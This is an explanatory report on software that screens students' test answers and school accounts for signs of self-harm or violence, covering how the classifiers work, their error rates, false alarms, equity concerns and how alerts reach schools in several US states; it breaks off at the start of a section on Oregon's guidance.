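# Privacy, consent and proportionality in automated monitoring of students' written work for signs of self-harm or violence

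## What is being monitored, and how did it begin?

Schools and testing companies use software to search students' writing for signs of suicide, self-harm, abuse or violence. The software flags passages, a person usually reads them, and the school hears about the ones that look serious. Some systems scan only what students type into a test. Others continuously scan school email, documents and web searches. Both kinds are common in the United States.

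When a student in Utah types "I want to die" into the state writing test, RISE, the company that runs the test, Cambium Assessment, passes the text through a program that looks for such sentences. A trained reviewer then decides whether the danger seems real (Ormerod, Patel and Wang, *Using Language Models to Detect Alarming Student Responses*, 2023). If the danger does seem real, Cambium notifies the Utah State Board of Education. *RISE Alert Papers* (Gough, Jameson and Hamblin, 2026), a memo to school administrators in Utah's Jordan School District, describes what happens next. The state board forwards the message to the district's director of assessment, who sends the school the student's details and the words in question. An administrator must meet the student the same school day. The school tells the parents even if the student was joking, and by then four adults, not necessarily including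 the student's teacher, may have read the sentence.

An alarming response is a piece of student writing that suggests danger to the student or to others. Testing companies also call it a "crisis paper" or "alert paper". The rubric that Ormerod and colleagues use covers suicidal thoughts, cutting, eating disorders, drug use, threats against other people, reports of abuse or bullying, severe depression, and pleas for help unrelated to the test. A flag marks a text that the software has selected for a person to read. An alert is the message that goes to a school or other authority about a flagged text, usually after a reviewer has confirmed the flag. A testing vendor is a company, such as Cambium, that runs and scores a test for a state or school. Response screening means reading students' test or assignment answers for signs of danger.

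### What human scorers did

People who scored tests by hand reported student writing that showed signs of self-harm or violence long before software did. Maine's teachers reported it when they scored the state's tests, and Measured Progress, a New Hampshire company, continued the practice when it took over the scoring. The company called these texts "crisis papers" and trained its readers to spot them. A spokeswoman told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that a single word could be enough to flag a paper. When only three grades took the tests, the state saw between three and ten cases a year. It then extended testing to every grade from three to eight, which brought the total, including the eleventh grade, to more than 105,000 students. Each crisis paper went back to the student's school system, where guidance staff talked with the student and often found no cause for concern.

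These figures are little help in judging how well human readers did the job. Measured Progress kept no count of its crisis papers, and nobody could know how many its readers had missed. The College Board, which runs the SAT, said that far below one percent of about three million test-takers a year wrote what it called "cry for help essays", which could still mean thousands of essays.

Under the rules in Cognia's *MCAS Scoring Specifications* (2018), scorers of Massachusetts tests did not see students' names. A scorer who found an "alert" paper passed it up a chain of specialists and managers, and the testing program gave the state the student's identity and school only at the end of that chain.

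Scorers in Maine and Massachusetts came upon alarming writing while marking, but officials in Torrance, California, searched for it deliberately. In February 1989, about 2,000 Torrance students took a writing test that asked them, depending on their grade, to advise a friend who had been offered pills, to write to a friend who could not give up marijuana, or to describe their feelings about a friend's drinking or drug use. After teachers had graded the essays, a second group of psychologists, counselors and administrators reread them for signs of drug problems and picked out up to 50 for follow-up. Nobody had told the students or their teachers about this second reading. One English teacher had told her class to invent an experience if they had none, and about half of them later said they had made things up, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Not-So-Private Lessons* (1989). The district's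 assistant superintendent replied that a test written for teachers to read is not private, and that school staff have a duty to find children in trouble.

British Columbia had a similar dispute nine years later. Markers gave the province's child protection ministry 46 test essays on the question "What does home mean to you?", and the ministry investigated some of the families, according to Tes (1998), a British education magazine. The head of the provincial civil liberties association accused the authorities of trawling for information. The president of the teachers' federation accepted that teachers must report suspected abuse, but objected that the essays might not be true and that nobody had warned parents what could follow. Provincial law required anyone who believed a child was at risk to notify the authorities. A marker who believed such an essay could therefore hardly keep quiet, so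 the real choices were what to ask in the test and what to tell families beforehand.

The killings at Columbine High School in Colorado in April 1999 brought the same pressure into ordinary classrooms. One of the school's English teachers said that the two killers' violent stories had worried her and that school officials had known of the essays, which they eventually judged harmless. Districts elsewhere told teachers to err on the side of caution. Granite City, Illinois, already required teachers to report at once any behavior that could lead to armed violence, under a policy adopted after an earlier shooting in Arkansas. Manzo (1999), in *Shootings Spur Move To Police Students’ Work*, also quotes Ennio Cipani, a psychologist who trained school staff. He said that another student could write the same essay and mean nothing by it, a difficulty that remains when software scores the writing.

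### How machine scoring removed the reader

The older practice worked only because people were already reading the essays. In 2023 the Texas Education Agency hired about 6,000 temporary scorers for the state's STAAR tests. A year later it expected to need fewer than 2,000 because a computer would score the written answers first, saving $15 million to $20 million a year (The Texas Tribune, 2024). Under the agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), people rescore at least a quarter of the answers written in English, and they also score answers that the scoring engine flags as unusual or borderline. Up to three-quarters may therefore have no human scorer. A plea for help might not reach a person if it were one sentence in a competent essay, although an answer consisting only of such a plea would probably register as off topic and go to a human scorer.

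Ormerod and Harris (2018) point out in *Neural network approach to classifying alarming student responses to online assessment* that scoring engines are designed only to judge whether a text answers the question, so a testing company needs a separate system to flag alarming responses. They were writing about the American Institutes for Research, whose tests took in about 90 million written responses a year. Its clients typically expected an alert within 24 hours, and people could not read so many responses in that time.

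Delay had also been a weakness of human scoring. Balaji Kodeswaran, a software executive at Cambium, recalls in Cambium Learning Group's *#CambiumImpact* that scorers often reached an essay days or even weeks after the student had submitted it. Then Cambium began moving its state clients to machine scoring, and people read fewer essays. The company built a screening program called Hotline to deal with both problems. In the 2022–23 school year, Hotline scanned 97.5 million pieces of text and flagged 187,500, and reviewers sent more than 22,000 of those on to schools and districts. A trade association's profile of the company, SIIA's *Empowering Educators with Innovative AI-Based Assessment Solutions* (2023), puts its reach at nearly a third of the nation's students. The scale is clearly larger than Maine's handful of crisis papers, though the comparison is loose because Cambium serves many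 states and scans short answers and comments as well as essays.

State governments began writing automated monitoring into their testing contracts. OSPI's *Concerning Test Response Alerts*, a one-page exhibit from Washington State's education office, tells companies bidding on its testing work to propose automated software that will "immediately identify" answers suggesting that a student needs urgent attention. Its examples include suicide attempts, sexual assault, neglect, bullying, alcohol or drug use, and criminal activity, many of which are not emergencies in the ordinary sense. The exhibit also notes that human scorers are trained to spot students calling for help, so Washington wanted the software in addition to human readers.

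Some people in the industry, including Burkhardt, Lottridge and Woolf (2020) in *A Rubric for the Detection of Students in Crisis*, consider machine detection "necessary" where tests are online and scored by software. Testing agencies could instead pay people to read every answer, and Ormerod and colleagues acknowledge that some do, although it is slow. In California, readers hired by the testing organization ETS still report worrying answers to school districts as part of the scoring process, according to ETS's *Crisis Alert Response System (CARS)*. Other organizations want software to support their graders. Valencia and Yao (2021), in *MTLHealth*, built a trial system for ACT, the college admissions testing company, and advised further evaluation before anyone used it on real tests. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now supplement the older scoring engines, as Lorié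 and Dadey report in *Artificial Intelligence in Large-Scale Assessment Programs* (2026), so people may well do even less of the reading in future.

### Monitoring the whole account

Account monitoring is the continuous scanning of everything a student writes, sends or searches for in a school account or on a school device. A school buys the service from a company such as Gaggle, GoGuardian or Securly and gives the company access. The best survey of the trade, *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), searched procurement records and an index of education products and found 14 such companies in operation. Twelve monitor students around the clock, including outside school. Ten report using artificial intelligence to flag what students do, and six report having a team of people who review the flags. The researchers took these details from the companies' websites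 between February and June 2024. Because the websites are advertising and leave things out, the count of six includes only companies that mention a review team, and others may have one.

Response screening covers only the text a student writes during a test, which the vendor usually scans after the student submits it. Account monitoring is not limited to tests or submitted work. Twelve of the 14 companies scan messages and documents, and eleven track web browsing. Six monitor at least some activity on personal accounts, and five monitor at least some activity on computers or phones that students own.

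Students' expectations about who will read their writing also differ between tests and monitored accounts. A student taking a state test knows that a stranger or a machine will score the essay, but may not know that anyone will search it for signs of danger. A student typing a message to a friend or a web search is not writing with such a reader in mind. O'Daffer and colleagues think it is unclear how much students and parents know about account monitoring.

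An alert from a test usually goes from the vendor to a state or district office and then to the school. Companies that monitor student accounts generally send alerts straight to school administrators. Ten of the 14 companies offer alerts after hours, and two say they will contact the police themselves when they see a need.

The boundary is not always clear. Utah's screening covers both the essays and the notes that students attach to other state tests, which students may well assume are private. A classroom essay is submitted work, but if a student drafts it in a school Google account, monitoring software may read each version before the teacher sees any. Most of the research and litigation concerns account monitoring, and findings about a student's midnight searches, for example, may not apply to an exam essay.

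### The terms of the dispute

Arguments about accuracy depend on four quantities, which are easier to distinguish in an invented example. Suppose students submit 100,000 answers, of which 12 are truly alarming. The software flags 100 answers for reviewers, including nine of the 12.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all texts that really are alarming responses | 12 in 100,000, or 0.012% |
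| Review rate | Fixed percentage of all texts that the software sends to human reviewers | 100 in 100,000, or 0.1% |
| Recall | Share of true alarming responses that the software flags | 9 of 12, or 75% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that are true alarming responses | 9 of 100, or 9% |

The software in this example finds most of the students in danger, but 91 of the 100 texts it sends to a reviewer are false alarms.

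Defenders of the monitoring point first to students who have told nobody else. For some students, Burkhardt and colleagues write, a standardized test is a way to disclose harm that might otherwise go unreported. Critics answer, as the Torrance teachers did in 1989, that the school is reading the work for a purpose the student didn't write it for. California's school superintendent at the time, Bill Honig, told the Los Angeles Times that adults who want children to write honestly, without censoring their own thoughts, have to tell them the ground rules. He was worried about what lawyers and researchers call a chilling effect, in which people write or say less because they expect someone to be watching.

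A school can tell students about the monitoring without asking for their agreement. Parents can give legal consent, but a child's own agreement, known as assent, is separate. The Jordan district in Utah has its schools log every alert, even those that raised no concern. Such an entry may become an education record, which is a record about a student that is kept by a school, or someone acting for it, and protected by the American privacy law FERPA. Whether the prospect of early help justifies the monitoring and record-keeping is a question of proportionality, which requires that an intrusion serve a legitimate aim, actually advance it, be no greater than necessary, and not do more harm than good.

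## How does the software pick out a response, and how often is it wrong?

The fullest public account of response screening comes from Cambium, the company that runs Utah's tests. In 2023, Ormerod and colleagues at Cambium described a program that scores every response for how alarming it looks and sends the highest-scoring ones to human reviewers. Cambium Learning Group says the program is retrained each year, so the 2023 error rates are for an earlier version than the one schools use now. They still seem to be the most detailed error rates that any testing vendor has published.

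### What counts as alarming

The program learns from texts that people have labelled alarming or normal, and it can't be much more consistent than those people were. Burkhardt and colleagues thought the existing guidelines for scorers inadequate for this purpose and proposed a rubric with three levels. Scorers who tried it largely agreed with one another. Cambium's summary of the rubric has five categories of alarming response:

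| Category | What it includes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to self | Suicidal thoughts or acts, self-harm, eating disorders, drug use | "I cut a lot" |
| Harm to another | Threats or admissions of violence, threats of sexual assault, threatening hate speech | "I hit my girlfriend" |
| Harm from another | Reports of abuse, sexual assault or bullying | "I get bullied" |
| Severe depression or trauma | Distress that is continuing or unresolved | "I wish I was dead" |
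| Specific, serious request for help | Pleas that have nothing to do with the test | "I hate my life, please help" |

The categories are broad, and their boundaries have changed. Ormerod and Harris published an earlier set of guidelines in 2018, when the program belonged to the American Institutes for Research. Those guidelines put any mention of a gun in the most urgent tier, even without a threat, and put "My uncle touches me" in a second tier, for texts that might need further review. The software at the time treated both tiers alike.

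A response is classed as alarming if its text fits the rubric, whether or not the student is at risk. A student who is well may write an alarming response as a joke. If a student who is planning suicide writes an ordinary essay about recycling, the response is not alarming, and Cambium's error rates do not include it as a miss.

### From essay to score

When a student submits an answer, the program cuts it into segments of up to 256 tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, so a full segment holds somewhat under 200 words. Each segment repeats the last 32 tokens of the one before, so a short sentence that falls across a boundary still appears whole in at least one segment. For example, an essay of 600 tokens becomes three segments, covering tokens 1 to 256, 225 to 480 and 449 to 600.

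Cambium splits the text partly for speed. Its language model can process at most 512 tokens at a time, and the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. Ormerod and colleagues observed that the alarming part of a response usually takes up only a few sentences, so the model rarely needs the whole essay to recognize it.

The model gives each segment a number between 0 and 1, and the highest number becomes the score of the whole text. If the three segments score 0.02, 0.91 and 0.03, the essay scores 0.91, whereas the average would be 0.32. One desperate sentence in the middle of an otherwise ordinary essay can therefore still give the essay a high score. Valencia and Yao instead averaged over chunks of 50 tokens in their trial system for ACT, so a sentence like that would have counted for less.

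The highest-score rule can misjudge a passage whose meaning depends on context, because the model scores each segment separately from the rest of the essay. For example, the opening paragraph of a story may make it obvious that the narrator is a soldier in 1916. If, 400 words later, the narrator wants to die, the model scores that passage without the opening. A human reviewer can correct the error, but only after the software has shown them the story.

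The program flags any new text that scores above a cutoff. To set the cutoff, Ormerod and colleagues ran the model on one million randomly chosen, unlabelled texts typical of what students submit, and looked at how the scores were spread. If the reviewers can read 0.1% of all texts, the cutoff is the score that 1,000 of the million exceed. The cutoff therefore depends on how much the reviewers can read, and nobody has to decide what level of danger would justify reading a student's work.

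Ormerod and Harris reasoned that a false positive has almost no downside, while a missed alert is serious. Tuning the program on that basis is sensible if a false positive only takes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, but this reasoning leaves out whatever the student loses when a stranger reads the passage for this purpose.

### Three generations of model

Cambium's program has used at least three kinds of model. The first counted words and weighted each one by its share of the text multiplied by the logarithm of (number of texts ÷ number of texts containing the word). A word that appears in every text gets a weight of zero, and a rare word such as "suicide" gets a high one. The method ignores word order, which makes it hard to distinguish a threat from an essay about threats.

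Ormerod and Harris wanted software that could take context into account. Students write "this test is so boring, kill me now" out of frustration, and an essay on gun control shares much of its vocabulary with a student's talk of getting a gun. Ormerod and Harris compared 17 designs and recommended a recurrent neural network, which processes words in sequence and retains information about earlier ones. Their version read each text in both directions and learned which words to weight most heavily.

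By 2023 Cambium had moved to Electra, a small language model already trained on general English text to spot words that another model had swapped in. Cambium's researchers then trained it further on about 1.24 million labelled texts, nearly all of them students' own answers. About 2% of the texts were alarming, well over a hundred times the natural rate, because a model trained on almost no alarming examples learns very little about them. A fifth of the alarming examples came from online forums and similar places. Cambium chose a small model for speed. A larger one, BERT, would have been about as accurate but taken about three times as long on similar equipment.

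Ormerod and colleagues compared the three generations on 1,000 alarming responses that human experts had reviewed. The table gives each model's recall at four review rates.

| Model | 0.05% reviewed | 0.1% reviewed | 1% reviewed | 4% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 61.3% | 69.8% | 88.0% | 94.1% |
| Recurrent network | 92.2% | 93.6% | 96.9% | 98.0% |
| Electra | 96.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

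Electra finds about as many alarming responses when people read 0.1% of texts as the recurrent network finds when they read 2%. Some of the progress probably came from better training data rather than better models. The same kind of recurrent network caught 86.2% of alarming responses at a 0.1% review rate in 2018, but Ormerod and Harris used a different set of test cases, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

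### What this means for a million answers

Ormerod and colleagues put the base rate at 0.012%, so a million responses would contain about 120 alarming ones. At a 0.1% review rate, reviewers would read 1,000 responses. With Electra's recall of 97.6%, those would include about 117 of the 120 alarming responses, and the software would miss about three. The other 883 responses reviewed would be false alarms, so precision would be just under 12%.

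| Model, at a 0.1% review rate | Texts flagged | Alarming responses found | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 1,000 | 84 | 36 | 8.4% |
| Recurrent network | 1,000 | 112 | 8 | 11.2% |
| Electra | 1,000 | 117 | 3 | 11.7% |

Raising the review rate from 0.1% to 1% would flag 10,000 texts and find about two more alarming responses. Reviewers would have to read nearly 4,000 extra texts for each additional alarming response they found. Cutting the rate to 0.05% would halve the reading and miss between one and two more alarming responses. On these figures, there is little reason to review much more than one text in a thousand, and a fair case for reviewing fewer.

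Precision follows a simple formula:

precision = base rate × recall ÷ review rate

The program is set to flag 1,000 texts and only 120 responses are alarming, so even a model with 100% recall would reach only 12% precision. The false alarms result mostly from how rare alarming responses are and how many texts the company chooses to review. A better model mainly reduces the misses, and a company that wants fewer false alarms has to lower the review rate.

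The base rate is uncertain. Ormerod and colleagues took it from the 2018 study, in which Ormerod and Harris scored 200,014 ordinary texts and had people read the 200 that scored as most alarming. Only 14 were true alerts, a precision of 7%. From those 14, and from how often their model caught known alerts, they estimated 77 to 90 alerts per million texts, which is lower than the 120 per million in the later paper. Nobody read the other 199,814 texts, so if the model could not detect some kind of alarming response, the estimate excludes it.

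### How far to trust the recall figures

The software missed about one in 40 of the 1,000 alarming responses it was tested on, a recall of 97.6%. That rate would hold for all the alarming responses students write only if the test cases were typical of them, and Ormerod and colleagues do not explain how they found the test cases. Human scorers may have come across some. If earlier versions of the program picked out most of the others, the test consists largely of responses that software can recognize and contains few of the oblique or oddly worded ones that no previous method caught. Recall on those could be much lower.

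The number of alarming responses that the software misses would be hard to check directly. At a rate of three missed responses in a million, a company that read unflagged responses at random would have to read about 330,000, on average, to find one. An easier test is possible where a state wants both human scorers and software to look for alarming responses, as OSPI does in Washington. The state could take the responses that its scorers found on their own and see what share the software had also flagged. This would work only if the scorers couldn't see the software's flags, and it would still leave out any responses that both had missed.

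Human scorers can also catch some of the model's mistakes. Ormerod and colleagues note that hand-scorers read some of the responses the model gets wrong, depending on where and how the student entered them. People read fewer responses as computers take over the scoring. From around 2016, New Jersey had one person and one computer score each piece of student writing, a former state testing director told Government Technology, but the state has since moved toward AI scoring. An ordinary scoring engine is a poor substitute for a human reader. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that scoring models typically overlook harmful content and may give such essays high marks. Those essays were morally objectionable rather than distressed, so the finding applies only indirectly to a student in trouble.

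It is also unclear whether the model's correct answers depend on the words that indicate a crisis. In *The Use of Annotations to Explain Labels*, Lottridge, Woolf and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark the words that justified a crisis label, then used two standard methods to estimate which words had most influenced an Electra model. The words these methods identified matched people's choices less well than people's choices matched one another. The methods only approximate what the model does, which may explain part of the mismatch. But if the model does rely on incidental words, it could fail when students' slang changes, and a test on older responses wouldn't reveal that.

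### What happened in use

Cambium Learning Group's *2022 Impact Report* gives counts for 2021–22, and the interview with a Cambium executive gives counts for 2022–23. Gaggle, which monitors school accounts, published similar counts for 2024–25 in its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025).

| System and year | Texts or items scanned | Read by people | Sent to schools or clients | Share of those read that went on |
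|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambium, 2021–22 (response screening) | 84 million | 145,000 (0.17%) | 13,700 | 9.4% |
| Cambium, 2022–23 (response screening) | 97.5 million | 187,500 (0.19%) | 22,000 | 11.7% |
| Gaggle, 2024–25 (account monitoring) | 6.9 billion | 8.7 million (0.13%) | 482,203 | 5.5% |

Cambium's 11.7% for 2022–23 happens to equal the precision calculated above, but it does not confirm the calculation, because reviewers were reading nearly twice the share of texts assumed there. With that share under review, a base rate of 0.012% would have given a precision of about 6%. Reviewers passed on about 225 texts per million scanned, nearly double the 120 alarming responses per million that this base rate implies.

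The old base rate was evidently too low for 2022–23. A count of 14 alerts could vary a lot by chance, but probably not enough to explain a gap this size. Students may have been in more distress after the pandemic than in 2018, or the newer model may have detected kinds of response the old one missed. Reviewers may also have become more willing to pass on doubtful cases. The share of scanned texts they passed on rose by more than a third in a single year. The published counts are not enough to separate these explanations.

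Cambium also counts fragments, essays and notes rather than students, and one upset student can produce several of them in a single test. Cambium Learning Group nevertheless equates its 13,700 escalated entries with 13,700 students who received support. The number of students could be smaller, and a message to a client does not show that anyone helped.

If the 2023 recall figures held in practice, the program would have failed to flag between 300 and 550 alarming texts in 2022–23. That is a small share of the total but still many children. If the test cases were unusually easy, the real number is higher.

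### Why a high precision figure can mislead

ACT's trial system, MTLHealth, seems far better than Cambium's at first sight. Valencia and Yao reported a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 88.6%. They trained separate language models on Reddit posts about mental health, abusive Wikipedia comments and tweets labelled by emotion, and combined the outputs to classify ACT essays. They also tried a model trained on essays that British 11-year-olds wrote in 1969, but left it out because it did so badly.

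The sample of ACT essays was very small. Valencia and Yao give its size as 102, but they also describe it as 42 disturbing essays and 80 normal ones, which makes 122. Their accuracy figures fit 122 better. For example, 113 correct out of 122 gives the 92.6% they report, and no whole number out of 102 does.

More than a third of these essays were disturbing, compared with Cambium's estimate of roughly one in 8,000 real answers. The reported figures are consistent with 37 true alarms and one false alarm among the 80 normal essays, a false-alarm rate of 1.25%. At that rate, a million real answers would produce about 12,500 false alarms, compared with 106 true ones, and precision would fall from 97.8% to less than 1%.

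Even that estimate is very uncertain, because 80 normal essays are too few to measure a small error rate. By the usual statistical standard, one false alarm in 80 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.03% to 7%, or from 300 to nearly 70,000 false alarms in a million answers. The trial suggests that the approach can separate clear cases, but a testing company can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect. The same caution applies to any vendor that advertises high accuracy without giving the share of alarming texts in its test sample.

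### How often schools find nothing wrong

Cambium's counts don't cover what happens after the company sends an alert. The school may judge the alert differently after someone talks to the student, and nobody seems to have published how often that happens with tests. The best evidence comes from the monitoring of student accounts in Lawrence, Kansas, where journalists obtained the district's records.

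Gaggle alerted the Lawrence school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). About a quarter of the nonissues, more than 200, came from homework. One student said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". She has since joined other students in suing the district. Gaggle also mistook students' pictures from a photography class for nudity.

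Gaggle says its staff review every potential concern before sending it to a district, so these alerts had supposedly already passed a human check. A reviewer at the company sees a screenshot and knows nothing about the student or the assignment, so it isn't surprising that the school often disagrees. If Lawrence were typical, only about 2% of the items that Gaggle's reviewers read would matter to a school. But it may well not be typical, and the district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms.

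Busy officials decided which alerts were a "nonissue," and they could have dismissed some students who needed help or kept some cases open out of caution. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. That claim is consistent with the dismissals, since a few dozen serious cases would fit easily among the roughly 400 alerts that officials did not dismiss.

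In the year to October 2024, Gaggle sent the school district in Vancouver, Washington, alerts about nearly 2,200 students, or roughly 10% of those enrolled. At the Vancouver School of Arts and Academics, the share was about one in four. Bryan and Lurye (2025) reported these counts in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, using records the district had released. Gaggle flagged more than 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for threats of violence. Many of the alerts were serious, but others concerned a student's essay on the importance of consent and a goofy chat between friends.

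Unlike Lawrence, Vancouver has no published count of false alarms, so its 10% could reflect widespread distress, oversensitive software or both. The arts school's rate could be a sign of oversensitive software, since its students may write more fiction and poetry than others, and one of them ended up in the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene. But they may also be more troubled than other students, or more willing to put their feelings in writing.

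The number of misses in account monitoring is even harder to know. Districts learn about some of them when a student comes to harm without an alert, but nobody has a list of the rest. A Vancouver counselor told Bryan and Lurye that students find a workaround once they know Gaggle is flagging them. No test of the software's recall will count a conversation that a student has moved to a friend's phone.

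### What vendors use now

Current descriptions of the software give little detail. Cambium calls its program a "purpose-built, Large Language Model", and in 2022–23 the program scanned every test within an hour of submission. The company was also considering whether to scan spoken answers from English proficiency tests, which would add speech recognition errors to those of the screening model. Most of these errors would affect students who are still learning English.

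In their March 2026 memo, Gough and colleagues tell Utah school administrators that alerts arise when a student uses "certain terms", on topics such as death, suicide or murder. That describes a keyword list, which is close to what Cambium's researchers had been trying to move away from since 2018. The description is probably a simplification, but it could lead a principal to think an alert means only that a forbidden word appeared. In fact, a model has scored the passage and a reviewer has read it.

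Account monitoring companies disclose even less. Four of the 14 that O'Daffer and colleagues examined mention an automated method without saying which one. Lurye found that companies do not disclose their false-alarm rates, so the public learns about them only where a school district has kept its own records.

The companies are now extending their software to students' conversations with chatbots. Education Week (2026) reported that Securly flagged about 2% of these as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4% of web searches. The company said it was too early to explain the difference, and noted that it had spent years refining its system for searches while its work on chatbots was new. Students may confide in a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine, or the new system may raise more false alarms, and the flag rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

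### Fiction, slang and unfamiliar English

Most of the false alarms that journalists have described involve language that would be frightening if meant literally. In 2018 a woman in Texas tweeted "I would die for you" about her cats. Social Sentinel, a company that monitored social media for the local school district, flagged the tweet as a possible threat and alerted four district officials, including the chief of police (Herold, 2019). Newer language models are much better at recognizing such idioms. It is less certain whether they can recognize fiction, because a first-person story may contain the same sentences as a real confession.

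That problem is worse when students have to write a story or describe a personal experience. The text alone may not show whether a student is making something up, and Ormerod and colleagues do not mention giving their model the question the student was answering. A reviewer who knows the student was told to write a ghost story can quickly dismiss a murder in it. A company could also measure the false-alarm rate for each prompt before using it in a test, and drop or reword those with the highest rates.

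The program's developers also took misspelling into account. Ormerod and Harris built their 2018 vocabulary of 1.12 million distinct words from about 160 million student responses. Only about 7% of those words were correctly spelled English. The rest were misspellings, made-up words and words from other languages. The software learned from context that "happems" means "happens", so a student who couldn't spell "suicide" still had a reasonable chance of being noticed.

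Dialect and second-language writing are harder to assess. A model may flag a phrase that is ordinary in one community because the phrase appeared mostly in violent contexts in its training data, and a reviewer from somewhere else may also read it as a threat. The student then has to explain an innocent sentence to an administrator. The model may also score a description of abuse as normal because a student who is still learning English used words that few students in the training data used, and that student gets no help.

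### Do the errors fall equally?

No published study in this field gives error rates by race, home language or disability. Ormerod and colleagues report a single recall figure for all students. SIIA's *Case Study Cambium Assessment Incorporated* (2023) describes how Cambium checks its AI for differences between groups, makes its training samples representative and reviews human scores for bias. These are sensible precautions, but the passage is about the engine that marks essays and gives no error rates for alerts.

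O'Daffer and colleagues name higher false-positive rates for Black students and excessive discipline of students with disabilities as possible harms of account monitoring. They had no measurements of these risks, so the suspicion, though reasonable, is not an established finding.

Even equal accuracy wouldn't guarantee equal treatment. O'Daffer and colleagues also conclude that companies more heavily monitor students whose only device is from their school. Suppose the software wrongly flags one item in 10,000, whoever wrote it. A student who does everything on a school laptop and produces 20,000 items a year would get about two false flags a year. A classmate who uses a phone for private matters and produces 5,000 would get about one every two years. The difference would come from family income, and a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal it. Response screening largely avoids this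 problem because students taking the same test write similar amounts.

Differences in misses between groups of students are difficult to measure with the data Cambium has described. If 100 of its 1,000 test cases came from students learning English, a recall of 97.6% would mean two or three misses and a recall of 93% would mean seven. Chance alone could produce that gap. The company would need several thousand such cases to be confident that the difference was real.

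False alarms would be much easier to compare across groups of students. Cambium's reviewers rejected about 165,000 flags in 2022–23, and each response carries information that identifies the student to the state. States hold data on students' race, disability and English proficiency, so they could work out how often reviewers rejected flags on each group's responses without anyone having to read more student writing.

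## Who receives a flagged response, and what may they do with it?

In Utah's Jordan School District, an alert about a test answer goes from Cambium to the state board, then to the district's director of assessment, and finally to the school. Cambium sends the text and the student's identity over a secure platform. According to Gough and colleagues, the director asks the school in an ordinary email to have someone meet the student, and sends the student's details and the flagged words in a separate secure message.

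If the concern still seems real after the required same-day meeting with the student, the school follows CSTAG, a standard procedure for assessing threats, and arranges help. The school tells the director within 24 hours that it has met the student and is dealing with the matter, and he reports back to the state board. The school also logs the event in Skyward, its student information system, even if nothing was wrong.

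The deadline for the meeting starts when the school learns of the flagged response, not when the student wrote it, so a message that arrives at six on a Friday evening could wait until Monday without anyone breaking the rule.

### Routes in other states

Oregon also uses Cambium, but its alerts no longer pass through the state office. Until late 2023, the state's education department processed them itself and filed any reports to the Department of Human Services, which handles child abuse cases. It then handed both jobs to the districts so that reporting would start sooner and students would get help faster, according to the Oregon Department of Education's *DTC Webinar Q&A* (2023).

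Cambium now puts each Oregon alert in a secure district inbox and emails staff that one is waiting. The Oregon Department of Education's *New DTC Orientation Session 3* (2025), a set of training slides for district test coordinators, says every district needs at least one backup person who can read alerts. The state sends a daily email about alerts awaiting review and contacts the school or district directly if nobody acknowledges one. If every contact is away, state staff work with Cambium to make sure someone reads it. The slides also say that an alert can come from anywhere a student writes freely or records speech.

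Districts in Oregon decide who opens the alert. In Beaverton, a member of the student wellness team reads it first and passes the details to the school's administrator, texting or phoning if it is urgent. In Woodburn, one of the test coordinator's two designated colleagues enters the alert in a spreadsheet for the school, and the coordinator phones the school's administrator to check that the alert has arrived. Beaverton's arrangement seems better for the student, since running tests doesn't teach a coordinator to judge a suicidal statement.

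In California, readers hired by ETS report alarming responses through the Crisis Alert Response System, which emails the district's test coordinator and superintendent. One of them must log in and acknowledge the case. If neither does within three business hours, the system sends reminders until one of them does, but only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. If those are also the business hours that count, an alert sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday would produce its first reminder at 9 a.m. on Monday. Washington State's bidding exhibit also describes a shorter route than Utah's. OSPI wants the contractor to send the text immediately to the district test coordinator, with access limited because the information is sensitive.

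| | Who receives the alert first | How fast people must act | Are parents told? | What remains on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah (Jordan district) | State board, then the district's director of assessment | School meets the student the same school day and reports back within 24 hours | Always | An entry in the student information system, even if there was no concern |
| Oregon | District test coordinator and other designated staff | State follows up if the district does not acknowledge the alert | Depends on the type of danger and on district policy | The district's own tracking sheet |
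| California | District test coordinator and superintendent | Reminders begin after three business hours | Left to district procedures | The student's exact words, searchable after the case closes |

Account monitoring companies generally have faster arrangements for nights and weekends. GoGuardian's *respond to email alerts*, a help page for its suicide-alert product Beacon, describes a list of school contacts. The software emails one person up to five times, then moves to the next if nobody has acted within a set interval. A similar list would be easy to add to a state test, although students usually take tests during school hours, when staff are more likely to be available.

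### How much the readers see

Recipients see different amounts of text. Jordan's schools receive the flagged language, and California's system stores the exact words that prompted the alert. Oregon's districts receive the student's entire response and the number of the test item, according to the Oregon Department of Education's *DTC Webinar Q&A* (2024). Sending only the flagged words keeps the rest of an essay private, but it also makes a violent sentence from a short story harder to recognize as fiction, and the student may be called in to explain it. Sending the whole response is probably better once a reviewer has decided to send something.

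Oregon's coordinators also asked whether the system could show that a colleague had already read an alert. The department explained that it could not, because its file system delivered each alert to every user with the right role and did not track what they did with it. This made duplicate work likely and meant the system had no record of which adults had read a student's words. The Oregon Department of Education's *Assessment Administration* page now directs staff to a newer system, Hotline Direct, which may have changed this.

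Some of the alerts came from a survey that students had reason to think was private. Oregon's education department runs the SEED Survey alongside its tests. In September 2023 it described the survey as anonymous and said that districts would get no data on individual students, but confirmed in the same set of answers that crisis alerts applied to it. By May 2024, district staff were asking why principals had received quotes from a confidential survey. The department replied that the survey was confidential unless a student wrote something suggesting a threat to safety, so someone could evidently trace such an answer to the student. It promised clearer wording for the next year.

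### What the school does with the student

Oregon's instructions for school staff are much more detailed than Utah's. The Oregon Department of Education's *Student Disclosure of Risk or Harm* (2026) follows the same five categories as Cambium's rubric and sets out a different response for each type of danger:

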